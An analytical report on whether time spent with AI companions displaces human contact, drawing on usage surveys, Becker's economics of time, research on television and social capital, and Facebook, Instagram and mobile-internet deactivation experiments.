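# The opportunity cost of human attention and care redirected toward AI companions

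## How time given to an AI companion can cost human contact

An AI companion is any AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not it was designed for that. Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI openly offer companionship, and such services have together drawn hundreds of millions of users, according to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that people use mostly for tasks and information, but it serves as a companion when someone turns to it for emotional support about a divorce.

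Much of the argument about AI companions concerns how conversations with them affect the user. A separate question is what the user would otherwise have done with the time. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. An hour with a companion might replace an hour of television, in which case nobody else loses much, or it might replace a phone call to a sister. Companions displace human contact if they reduce the time or closeness people have with one another, and supplement it if they leave it unchanged or increase it. Both effects can easily occur in different people, but not in the same person over the same month.

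### How many people use AI companions

The answer depends heavily on what the person asking counts as companionship. On 17 November 2026, Gallup released a survey conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gallup's web page introducing the report, *Boston Children's Hospital*, describes its subject as friendship online and in person, with "emerging AI companionship" as one strand, and names Pinterest beside the hospital in its title. According to a Russian-language account by Antipov (2026), *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries answered the survey between 28 May and 21 August.

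Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that a third (33%) of the young people Gallup surveyed had used AI as a companion. Gallup counted advice separately, and 68% had asked AI for it. Some of that advice must have been about friends, parents and break-ups, so a definition of companionship that included all emotional support would probably give a figure above a third. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was in the middle.

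Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar share when it asked adolescents and young adults in 11 countries whether they have an AI companion. More than a third said they do, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Having an AI companion seems to imply more than having used AI as one, so the two figures may be close partly by luck.

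Before an experiment with warmer and colder chatbots, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults whether they had used AI for "companionship, social interaction or emotional support" in the past year. They found that 33% had, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of the users, 68% had turned to general-purpose assistants and 5% to a product designed for companionship, so a survey that asked only about companion apps would miss nearly all of this use. The sample matched the UK census on its main characteristics, but everyone in it had agreed to spend a month talking to an AI, which may have put off people who dislike the idea.

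According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of adult internet users in the United States have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9% of adults online, consider the system a friend, so estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend heavily on the definition.

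Message counts can understate how many people turn to chatbots for companionship. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sorted ChatGPT messages by subject and found that 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were for games and role-play. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* concludes from these figures that the AI companion is largely a myth, but they are not enough to show this. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still about 47 million. Someone who sends a hundred work queries a month and two messages about a failing marriage adds little to the count of relationship messages, but would answer yes to the question Kirk and colleagues asked. Sorting by subject also misses the person who talks about football with a chatbot because nobody else is around.

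OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides use by purpose and puts 11% under "Expressing", a category of personal reflection, exploration and play. Some of that is idle fun, and some requests for relationship advice presumably fall under "Asking", which accounts for 49%. The share of use that is companionship could therefore be higher or lower than 11%.

None of these figures measures time spent, which is needed to estimate the opportunity cost. The 4% of UK adults who use AI this way every day matter far more to that estimate than the much larger group who tried it once last winter.

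### Why an hour has a price when the app is free

The economist Gary Becker worked out how to put a price on time outside work. In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), he argued that the full cost of an evening at the theatre is the price of the ticket plus the value of the time, because the playgoer could have used those hours for something else. Most economists at the time counted only the ticket.

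His argument starts from the idea that people don't want goods as such. They combine goods with their own time to produce what they do want, which Becker calls commodities. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's evening; sleeping takes a bed and a night. A household then faces two limits. Its spending can't exceed its wages plus any other income, and its hours of work and of everything else must add up to the hours available. Becker's step is to notice that these are really a single limit, because a person can turn time into money by working more. Put together, and with a constant hourly wage, they give:

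spending on goods + (wage × hours not worked) = other income + (wage × all hours)

The right-hand side is what Becker calls full income, the most money a person could have by working every available hour. People spend it by buying goods or by forgoing earnings. The full price of an activity is therefore the cost of the goods it uses plus the wage multiplied by the hours it takes.

For someone who could earn £15 an hour, a three-hour play with a £30 ticket costs £75 in full, because they also forgo £45 in earnings. An hour with a free companion app costs them £15 in forgone earnings. If the app charged £20 a month and they used it for an hour a day, the subscription would add only about 67p to the cost of each hour, so a paid app would cost them little more than a free one.

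Wages are a convenient measure of what time is worth, but sometimes a poor one. A 15-year-old or a pensioner may have no paid work to give up, and many employees can't choose to work an extra hour in the evening. Their time is still worth whatever they would have gained from its next best use. That may be a phone call to a sister, which has no market price. For a question about human contact, it makes more sense to measure time in minutes than in money.

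Becker's paper allows different hours to have different values, so a weekday afternoon and a weekend night are separate resources. An hour with a companion at two in the morning mostly takes time from sleep, since few friends are awake, while the same hour at seven in the evening may replace a family dinner. Becker also has to assume that when the same time serves two purposes, its cost can be split cleanly between them. That split is hard to make when someone talks to a companion while washing up, and they may be giving up very little.

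Becker observed in his *Nobel Lecture* that economic growth has multiplied goods and services while the day has stayed at 24 hours, so time becomes more valuable as goods become more abundant. Conversation with a machine is now one of those abundant goods, but people still have the same number of hours to divide between it and everything else.

### Three ways to lose contact and two ways to gain it

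An hour spent with an AI companion always takes the place of something else, but not necessarily time with other people. There are several ways it could reduce human contact.

An AI companion can reduce human contact most directly by taking up time the user would have spent with other people. Kirk and colleagues note that heavy use of social media and smartphones can crowd out sleep, exercise and socialising, and only the last of these is human contact. How much human contact a user loses to a companion therefore depends on how they spent that time before.

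A companion can also meet the need that would have sent someone to a friend. People often call each other because something has gone wrong and they want to talk about it. If ten minutes with a chatbot settles the matter, the person doesn't call, and so doesn't hear about other things, such as the friend's new job. Becker's theory would predict this. Human company takes a lot of time per unit of comfort, because people have to travel, make arrangements and listen in turn. When a quicker source of comfort appears, human company takes longer than the alternative, and people tend to choose less of it.

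Finally, an AI companion may make human company less appealing by comparison. It is available at any hour and has no bad day of its own to talk about, so after some months of using it, a person may find a tired or distracted friend poor company. Human contact could then fall even in hours when the app is closed. Some survey answers point in this direction. Elon University found that some users prefer interacting with AI to dealing with humans. Fox News reported that, in a study by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, teenagers aged 13 to 17 found talks with AI companions as satisfying as talks with real-life friends, or more so. In the Young Life survey, most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This last result is weak evidence that human company has lost its appeal, because nearly everyone has a relative they wouldn't confide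 in. Showing such a loss would take a finding about their closest friends.

But a companion can also serve as practice for human contact. Some users in Elon University's survey role-play situations they might meet in romantic or other settings. A shy person who has rehearsed asking a colleague to lunch may go on to ask. The practice leads to more human contact only if people follow through, and the survey didn't measure whether they did.

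Companions may also make human contact easier by relieving distress. Someone who is anxious or ashamed often avoids people, and if talking to a chatbot eases those feelings, they may answer a message they had been ignoring. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier work that found better mood and less loneliness among users.

When a user feels better after a chat, the chat may have met their need for company, or it may have given them relief that makes it easier to see people. If loneliness works like hunger, as a discomfort that drives people to seek company, easing it removes that drive. If it works more like an injury that keeps people at home, easing it lets them go out. Both are plausible, and the first may be truer of mild loneliness and the second of severe loneliness. Deciding between them requires measuring what people do after they chat, because even strong evidence that companions make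 people feel better is consistent with both.

### A formula for the net change

These gains and losses fit into a single line:

change in human contact = −(companion minutes × share taken from people) + contact the companion leads to

Suppose someone spends 60 minutes a day with an AI companion, and would otherwise have spent 12 of those minutes with other people and the other 48 on things like television, scrolling and sleep. Suppose too that the companion leads to 5 minutes a day of new human contact, perhaps because the user has gained the confidence to call an old friend. The user then loses a net 7 minutes of human contact a day, or about 43 hours a year.

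The result depends heavily on the share of companion time that would otherwise have been spent with people. If an hour with the companion comes with 5 minutes of new human contact, the user breaks even when that share is one twelfth (about 8%). Above that, the user loses human contact overall, so the same app increases contact for someone who gives up an hour of scrolling each day and reduces it for someone who gives up an hour with a spouse. The share probably also changes as use grows. The first 20 minutes a day may replace idle time on a bus, but the user may not have enough idle time to fill three hours.

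Here, "share" has to mean the minutes of human contact lost for each minute spent with the companion, and it can be greater than one. If a ten-minute chat leads someone to cancel an hour's visit, they lose six minutes of contact for each minute in the app, and the other 50 minutes go to something else. This can happen when a companion meets the need for company or makes human contact seem worse by comparison. A study that logged only time in the app and assumed that each minute displaced at most one minute of contact would understate this kind of displacement.

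### The friend who is not called

When a user spends less time with other people, those people lose contact too. If the user in the example loses 12 minutes a day with a friend and gains 5 with the same friend, the friend also has 7 fewer minutes of contact each day. If the 5 new minutes go to someone else, the friend loses all 12. If the lost time was a family dinner with three other people, each of the three loses that time.

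Economists call a loss like this an externality because it falls on someone other than the person who makes the choice. The user gets an hour of conversation that they presumably found worth having, and they may reasonably value it more than 12 minutes on the phone. The friend gets no part of that hour and had no say in the decision. A companion can therefore be good for the user and still leave the user and the friend worse off taken together. Becker's full price omits the friend's loss because it covers only what the hour is worth to the person who spends it.

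How much the loss matters depends on who loses the contact. A friend with a busy social life may easily replace 12 lost minutes, but for a widowed father whose daughter is the only person who calls, they could be most of the day's conversation. The externality can also be positive. A friend who has been taking distressed calls at midnight for months may be glad of the rest and have more patience for the calls that still come. When many people take up companions at once, their friends hear from others less and so have more reason to take one up too.

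Surveys of users can't measure any of this. Gallup, Elon University, and Kirk and colleagues all asked people about their own use and feelings. Researchers would have to ask the father to learn what he lost.

### Why contact and loneliness need separate measures

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking the relationships one wants, so a person can be lonely in a crowded house or content with one visitor a week. The White Hatter's *Digitally Connected but Lonely* (2026) describes a report by the Child Mind Institute, an American children's mental health charity, in which lonely teenagers and their less lonely peers had nearly identical levels of digital connection. Even so, 72% of the teenagers said that doing things together online helped them feel connected.

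In Gallup's survey, six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and those who do rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with people in person. Yet respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Scrolling may relieve loneliness in the moment without making it less frequent. People may also expect little from a video feed, and so rate it as helpful even when it helps only slightly.

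In studies of companions, a result on loneliness can't stand in for a result on time spent with other people, or vice versa. If the user in the worked example felt less lonely after a month, a loneliness questionnaire would record a benefit and a diary of time spent with others would record a loss of 7 minutes a day, and both would be correct. The reverse could also happen if a companion encouraged someone to see more people, and the new acquaintances made them more aware that they lacked a close friend. The user's loneliness score also doesn't measure the friend's loss.

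### Why users and non-users are hard to compare

Young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. People who choose a technology already differ from those who don't, which researchers call selection. Selection alone could produce the whole gap, even if using AI as a friend didn't make anyone lonelier.

Suppose that AI companions have no effect on anyone, and that 300 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely. Half of the lonely people and a fifth of the others try a companion. Of the 290 users, 150 (52%) are lonely, compared with 150 (21%) of the 710 non-users. A survey would show that users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though companions didn't cause the difference.

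Comparisons of contact have the same weakness. People who already spend their evenings alone have good reason to try a companion and little time with others to lose, but they appear in the data as users who see hardly anyone. Selection can also hide harm. In the UK survey by Kirk and colleagues, the odds of having used AI for companionship fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a person 30 years older had a little over half the odds. If younger adults also see their friends more often than older adults do, users as a group could look sociable even while companions were reducing their time with people.

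A third factor may lead young people both to be lonely and to use an AI companion. Gallup found that young people with no friendships, online or in person, were notably likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after accounting for country, gender, age, how urban their area was and how good their relationship with their parents was. A teenager without such an adult might well have few friends and also confide in a chatbot, without either causing the other. Gallup's researchers wrote that their findings on online friendships and AI "do not establish whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships", and that they couldn't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI or the other way round.

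Statistical adjustment can account only for factors the survey measured, which may not include shyness or a recent break-up. A panel study, which surveys the same people more than once, can give some evidence of whether the loneliness or the companion came first. A randomised trial goes further by assigning the companion by chance, so that both groups start with about the same share of lonely people.

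## Television's arrival and time for clubs, neighbours and politics

The best-known argument that a household technology took people away from one another is about television. The political scientist Robert Putnam made it in *Tuning In, Tuning Out* (1995), a lecture on why Americans were leaving clubs, unions and political parties. Time diaries from 1965, 1975 and 1985 implied that informal socialising had fallen by perhaps a quarter, and time spent on clubs and organisations by about half. Attendance at meetings about town or school affairs fell by 39% between 1973 and 1993. Putnam described the decline as a loss of social capital, the networks, norms and trust that help people act together.

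### The case against television

Putnam began by ruling out other explanations for the decline in group membership. Long working hours didn't explain it, because the people who worked longest belonged to more groups than others did. They cut back on television instead, watching almost 30% less than everyone else. Incomes didn't explain the decline either, since rich and poor were both dropping out.

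Americans' membership in associations did vary with their year of birth. After adjusting for education, people born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 associations each, and people born in the late 1960s to about 1.1. About 10% of American homes had a television in 1950 and 90% had one by 1959, so the generations that joined less were mostly those that had grown up with a set. The dates don't match perfectly, because the decline began with people born in the early 1930s, and someone born in 1932 was already 18 in 1950.

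Heavy viewers also belonged to fewer groups and trusted other people less than light viewers of the same age, education and income. Newspaper readers showed the opposite pattern, and people who read more newspapers than average and watched less television belonged to 76% more organisations than those who mainly watched. From comparisons like these, Putnam estimated that the growth in viewing might account for a quarter to a half of the fall in social capital. In *Bowling Alone* (2000) he settled on about a quarter, and estimated that each extra daily hour of viewing reduced most forms of civic activity by roughly 10%.

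These estimates are valid only if viewing causes the difference, but disliking meetings could also lead people to stay in and watch television. Putnam acknowledged this problem, saying he had enough evidence to indict television but not to convict it.

His own figures also suggest that the increase in viewing could have come entirely from new free time rather than from time spent on clubs. Americans were watching about three hours a day, roughly a third more than in 1965, an increase of about five hours a week. He also cites an estimate that they gained five hours of free time a week between 1965 and 1985. If television took up only this new time, it would still have had an opportunity cost, because some of those hours might have gone to clubs. But the halving of club time would need a different explanation.

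### What people were watching

Some critics doubted there had been much of a decline. A reply to Putnam in *The American Prospect* (2001) argued that his measures missed some forms of public participation. Pippa Norris, in *Does Television Erode Social Capital?* (1996), noted that comparative research had found no uniform fall in turnout across advanced democracies, all of which had television by then.

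Her main objection was that Putnam had treated television as a single experience. Shah (1998), in *Civic Engagement, Interpersonal Trust, and Television Use*, reports that she found in a survey of American political participation that people took part more if they watched more news and current affairs, but less if they watched more television overall. Shah's own analysis of 3,613 replies to a 1995 postal survey also found that the link between television and civic life depended on the type of programme. Another analysis he cites found that viewers of upbeat sitcoms such as *Friends* were more trusting than other people.

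Selection could still explain all of these results. Someone who already goes to council meetings is more likely to want the evening news, and a trusting person may enjoy a programme about friends. But the results do show that hours of viewing are a crude measure, because an hour of television can be associated with more or less civic activity, depending on the programme.

Later surveys provide little support for Putnam. In *Media and Social Capital*, Campante, Durante and Tesei (2021) compared the spread of television with survey answers from nearly 200,000 people in 36 countries between 1990 and 2020, and found almost no relationship between television and group membership. By then, though, most homes in most of these countries already had a set, so there was little variation left to study.

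### Places that got television late

Better evidence comes from places that television reached at different times, for reasons unrelated to how sociable people were. In the 1970s the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams studied three Canadian towns. One, which she called Notel, had no reception because it lay in a valley, while the second had one channel and the third had several. She collected data just before television reached Notel and again two years later. Putnam reports that television's arrival reduced participation in social, recreational and community activities among people of all ages.

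This was the only causal study he could rely on, but just one town in it gained television. Anything else that happened there in those two years, such as an employer closing, could have contributed to the fall.

South Africa's government kept television out of the country until 1976. Diana Mutz, Donald Roberts and D. P. van Vuuren (1993) studied how schoolchildren there spent their time, using data from eight years around television's arrival. The clearest declines were in time spent on other media, such as cinema and radio. This is much less worrying than the Notel result, because a child who watches television at home instead of going to the cinema may still be watching with the same friend.

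### Mountains and missed meetings in Java

*Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) compares more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, surveyed in 2003 and 2004. Mountains stand between some of the region's villages and the cities that broadcast to them, so villages close to one another can receive different numbers of channels. Olken compared villages within the same district, adjusting for factors such as elevation and distance from towns. He also checked whether villages with good reception had been different to begin with. After he dropped two unusual subdistricts out of 155, reception had no clear relationship with any of 24 other characteristics, including the clubs that villages had in 1990, before private television.

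With each extra channel, villagers watched about 7 more minutes of television a day. They also listened to 7 more minutes of radio, probably because places with good television reception tend to have good radio reception too. The effects are therefore those of about 14 more minutes a day of television and radio combined.

Villages with an extra channel had about 7% fewer social groups. Adults there also went to 11% fewer meetings, according to the heads of hamlets, who listed every group and its attendance. The differences were smaller in villagers' own answers. They took part in 4% fewer types of group and went to about one fewer meeting in three months, compared with an average of 23. The difference in meetings they reported could easily be due to chance.

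Fourteen extra minutes of television and radio a day is about 21 hours over three months. If the missed meeting would have lasted two hours, organised groups lost roughly a tenth as much time as television and radio gained. Most of the rest presumably came from activities like resting, or took no time from other activities because people had the radio on while they cooked.

Villagers also seemed to visit each other less, although not in every version of Olken's analysis. He used their reports of social visits to check whether friends made up for the missed meetings by gathering around a television. Visits to and from homes without a television fell most. He suggests that people who owned a set increasingly preferred to stay in and watch it, which would have left neighbours without one with less company.

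When a group closes, people who don't watch television also lose a reason to meet and, often, a way to save. Many Javanese groups run a savings club, in which each member pays in at every meeting and members take turns receiving the whole pot. Each extra television channel was associated with about 14% fewer of these groups, and members of the remaining ones didn't pay in more to compensate.

Campante and colleagues use a simple model of collective action that helps explain how such losses could spread. Someone who joins a project gains a benefit *b* if enough others join, and loses a cost *c* if too few do. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success, *p*, is high enough:

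p ≥ c / (b + c)

Suppose people gain three times as much when enough others join as they lose when too few do. They will then join if they see at least a 25% chance that enough others will. When a few regulars stop coming, the rest may lower their estimate of that chance, and some of them will stop too. Entertainment could have the same effect on people with plenty of spare time if it makes them think nobody else is interested.

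The share of villagers who said that people in general can be trusted was also about 4 percentage points lower with each extra channel, against an average of 25%. Olken takes this as a sign that television and radio changed villagers' attitudes as well as how they spent their time. The lower trust could also be a result of the missed meetings, since Shah found that joining groups leads to trust more than the reverse.

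A second comparison, covering all of rural Indonesia, found an effect in the same direction. Areas outside the capital had only one station until 1993, after which private stations spread unevenly. Between 1991 and 2003, each channel a subdistrict gained lowered the chance that a resident had taken part in any social organisation in the past three months by 2.4 percentage points.

The value of the lost meetings is less clear. All the villages in the Java survey were building a road with public money, and held open meetings to plan the work and check the spending. Attendance was 3% lower with each extra channel, but about as many people spoke. Engineers who dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their true cost found no more money missing in villages with better reception, so there was no sign of the worse local government that Putnam's theory predicted. But road spending doesn't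 measure how much evenings with neighbours were worth to the people who missed them.

### Italian children and entertainment television

In Indonesia, the new channels carried a mixture of news and entertainment. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) studied channels that carried almost only entertainment. Silvio Berlusconi, who later became Italy's prime minister, built the Mediaset network in the early 1980s. It showed soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, and had no news until 1991. Viewers could already get news and educational programmes from the public broadcaster, so the study measures the effect of adding entertainment to the television they already had.

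About half of Italy's population could receive Mediaset well in 1985, and 98% could by the end of 1990. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) estimated reception in the country's 8,100 municipalities, using records of all 1,710 transmitters the network had in 1985 and a model of how terrain weakens a signal. They compared places with stronger and weaker signals within the same small area. By 1990, the places that got Mediaset before 1985 had received it for an average of 7 years, and the others for 4.

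The researchers matched reception to national election surveys from 1994 to 2013. Among people who were under 10 in 1985, a signal one standard deviation stronger made them 10 percentage points less likely to belong to any association as adults, and 13 points less likely to be interested in politics. The true figure for associations could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points. People who were older when the channels arrived showed no clear effect.

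This pattern is hard to explain by television simply replacing evenings at the club, because the adults who watched most should then have soon dropped out. Italians over 55 watched about three hours a day in 1983, nearly as much as young children, yet they showed no clear loss of membership. The loss appeared in people who had been too young to join a union or a party, and it persisted into adulthood. Perhaps they spent less of their childhood in group activities and never got into the habit of joining. That would fit Putnam's argument about generations much better than his argument about hours spent watching.

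The children may also have learned something from the programmes. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, suggest that Mediaset shaped political attitudes by promoting particular values rather than by weakening viewers' abilities and social ties. If they are right, what people watched mattered more than what they would otherwise have done with the time.

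### Voting

Early access to Mediaset, Berlusconi's television company, changed how Italians voted. In 1994, a stronger signal raised the vote for his party by about 0.9 percentage points. Durante and colleagues found no fall in turnout from early access in any of the six elections from 1994 to 2013, and a small rise in the last.

Results from other countries vary. In the United States, television reached some cities years before others. Campante and colleagues describe a study by Matthew Gentzkow which found that television contributed to the sharp fall in turnout after 1950, especially in local elections. Entertainment-only cable channels also reduced turnout in Norway's local elections, most of all among less educated people. But Swedes who started watching commercial television became better informed and more likely to vote, especially if they had known little about politics before. Radio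 raised turnout in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s.

In the reviewers' explanation, the effect depends on what political information the new medium adds and what it displaces. Radio brought news to people who had little of it, whereas American television brought far more entertainment than news. In Sweden, people who tuned in for the entertainment seem to have also picked up some news.

### Which activities give way first

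Media researchers have long expected a new medium to displace whatever already served the same need, an idea known as functional similarity. The South African results fit this idea well. Television tells stories, like the cinema, but people can watch it at home without buying a ticket.

The Javanese results fit only in part. Religious groups, which meet a need that soap operas don't, held up. But the largest falls were in groups connected with village government: neighbourhood associations, school committees, and volunteer teams that maintain shared facilities. Hardly anyone joins a school committee for the reasons they watch a soap opera. People may instead have given up the activities they liked least once evenings at home became more enjoyable.

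An AI companion listens and responds, so it most resembles a conversation with a friend or partner. Functional similarity therefore suggests that AI companions, unlike television, would threaten confidences between close friends more than committee meetings. If the evidence from Java is a better guide, committees could lose members as well.

### Attachment to people on screen

Television had already offered a kind of company. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how viewers come to feel that they know a presenter who looks into the camera and chats as if to a friend. They called this a para-social relationship. It is one-sided, because the performer controls it and doesn't know that the viewer exists. One of their examples was a radio host known only as the Lonesome Gal. She spoke to each listener as though they were alone together, and men wrote to her proposing marriage.

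Such attachments can bring comfort. Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg (2009) found that people turned to favourite programmes when they felt lonely, and reported feeling less lonely while watching them. In one experiment, thinking about a threat to a close relationship lowered people's mood and self-esteem, but thinking about a favourite programme protected them against this. Programmes they just happened to watch didn't help. The experiments measured feelings, not whether anyone then called the person they had been worrying about.

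### What changes when the screen answers back

A family can watch a quiz show together and argue over the answers, so some of the viewing time in all these studies must also have been human contact. People usually talk to an AI companion alone, so an hour with one probably displaces more human contact than an hour of television does.

A companion also replies, which the Lonesome Gal couldn't. This makes it a closer substitute for a friend, and so a greater threat to time with friends. But it also lets a companion help someone word an apology to their brother or remind them that choir practice starts at seven. Television could interest viewers in public affairs, but it couldn't respond to anything in their own lives. A minute with a companion can therefore reduce or increase human contact more than a minute of television could.

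For now, AI companions take up far less time than television did. Television took up about 40% of Americans' free time, and nearly everyone watched it. Only 4% of the UK adults surveyed by Kirk and colleagues used AI as a companion every day. At that rate, a club with 30 members would have about one daily user, and could easily survive losing that member. Damage to clubs on the scale Putnam described would require much wider use, or heavy use concentrated in the groups that clubs depend on.

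The Italian results are a reason for caution about children. The people who became less likely to join associations were under 10 when the channels arrived, and the researchers could detect the effect only once those children had grown up. If AI companions affect children in a similar way, a study that follows children for a few months will miss it.

Television's history can't settle whether people who use AI companions volunteer, vote or join groups less than they otherwise would. Mountains don't block companion apps in some villages and not others, so researchers will find it harder to copy Olken's comparison, but they could still copy his questions. He asked people which groups they had attended in the past three months, and separately asked the heads of hamlets which groups existed and how many people came. Asking organisers as well is useful because they will probably notice absences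 that users may overlook.

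## What people did when they left Facebook or lost mobile internet

Three years after Putnam's lecture, *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) raised a similar alarm about the internet. The study followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with the family members they lived with, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet heavily to communicate, and communicating usually does people good.

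The effects were small, and the study had no comparison group of families who stayed offline. In *Internet Paradox Revisited*, Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2002) followed 208 people from the same project for three years and found that the harm had faded. The users may have become better at fitting the internet into their lives, but the internet had also changed. Someone who went online in 1995 knew few other people there, but by 1998 they could probably email relatives. Early findings about a communication technology can therefore be correct and still go out of date, which is a reason for caution about studies of the first AI companion users.

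The 2002 paper also covered 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In this group, using the internet was generally associated with more communication and social involvement, but extraverts and people with plenty of social support did better, while introverts and people with little support did worse. The researchers called this a "rich get richer" pattern. It makes sense for a tool that connects people, since those with more friends have more people to write to. Neither sample came from a randomised trial, so people whose social lives were already improving may have found more reasons to go online.

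### What a minute online replaces

The economist Scott Wallsten estimated what people do less of when they spend time online in *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online?* (2013). He used 2003 to 2011 data from the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did on one day. Each hour of online leisure was associated with about 17 fewer minutes of other leisure, 16 fewer of work and 7 fewer of sleep. Television and video made up about half of the 17 minutes, and offline socialising only 3 minutes, with a little more from parties.

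About 5% of online time was therefore taken from time with people, below the 8% break-even share in the earlier example of a companion user.

The survey samples different people each year, so Wallsten had to compare people who spent more time online with people who spent less. Forman notes this in a comment on the chapter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics stresses that the results are correlations. Someone at home with flu, for example, may spend the day on a computer, miss work and see nobody, but the computer didn't cause the missed work or the isolation. The survey's category of computer leisure also leaves out games and email, so these estimates would miss an evening of email that replaced a visit.

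### Paying people to leave Facebook

Deactivation experiments avoid much of this problem by paying existing users to stop using the platform for a time and choosing at random who stops. Earlier Facebook trials were often tiny. The appendix to *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) lists one in which 63 students looked at either their own profile or a mirror for three minutes.

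Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About three in five named a price below $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of these people to leave, and found from their public profiles that more than 90% stayed away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) later applied this design to ChatGPT.

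Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People said they also spent less time on other social media and more time offline, including watching television alone and being with family and friends. An index of wellbeing rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers singled out improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, but not in loneliness.

Facebook had also been a useful source of news. People who left spent 15% less time on news and knew less about current events, because they didn't make up the loss from other sources. They also held less polarised views on politics. After the four weeks ended, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. Perhaps some had broken a habit, or found they liked the alternative more than they expected.

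These accounts of time use depend on memory, and someone who was paid to leave Facebook may remember a dinner with friends more easily than twenty extra minutes on YouTube.

### When phones recorded the time

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that used phones to check this. Its main sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Before the 2020 presidential election, a randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off for six weeks, while the rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so the comparison shows the effect of five more weeks away. Meta, which owns both platforms, was a partner in the research, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

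In Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' 2025 working paper of the same title, just over a quarter of participants let the researchers track which apps they used. Leaving Facebook cut time in its app by 37 minutes a day, but time on all apps fell by only 9 minutes. About three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps, including Instagram, TikTok and web browsers. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day in its app but about as long on their phones as before.

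Even if people spent all 9 of those minutes with friends and family, that would be only a quarter of the time they stopped spending on Facebook. The phone data show no sign that people who left Instagram had extra time for others. Participants' answers about time offline in the earlier experiment now look too optimistic.

Mood still improved slightly. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety rose by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The Instagram evidence was weaker because the result no longer met the researchers' own standard once they adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

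People who left Instagram didn't spend more time offline, so their better mood probably didn't come from seeing more people. Allcott and colleagues think it came mostly from differences between using Instagram and using the apps that replaced it.

### Blocking the whole mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, also removed the substitutes. They asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online from a computer. Half started immediately, while the other half served as a comparison group for two weeks before starting.

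Phone use in the group that started first fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day, while the waiting group's barely changed. Wellbeing rose by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.09 in the waiting group. Participants also reported spending more time in the offline world and felt more connected to other people. Their time on calls and messages stayed about the same.

This looks like much better evidence of displacement than the Instagram result, but it doesn't show how much human contact people gained. The offline measure combined in-person socialising with exercise, nature, hobbies and reading books. People rated whether they had done more or less of each than usual, so their answers can't be converted into minutes. For time use, the researchers also pooled both groups and compared each person before and after the block, which loses some of the protection of random assignment.

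The participants were also unusually willing. About 83% were motivated to use their phones less, and all of them knew the study was about phones and wellbeing. Even so, only a quarter kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days.

The two experiments may differ mainly in which alternatives they left available. Someone without Instagram can still open TikTok, while someone whose phone has no internet has to find something else to do on the bus. For many people, the best alternative to one app is another app, so taking away a single companion service might send its users to a general-purpose assistant or a video feed and do very little for their friends.

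Asking people to cut down on social media without removing their access achieves even less. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which researchers told more than 870 young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health didn't improve, but most of them went over the limit, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of the advice than about what would have happened if people had followed it.

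None of these measures captures divided attention. Castelo and colleagues cite a finding that about 95% of smartphone owners had used their phone during their most recent social occasion. If a couple scrolling on a sofa put their phones away, they may have a much better conversation, but a time diary would record the same amount of time together.

### The case that little contact is lost

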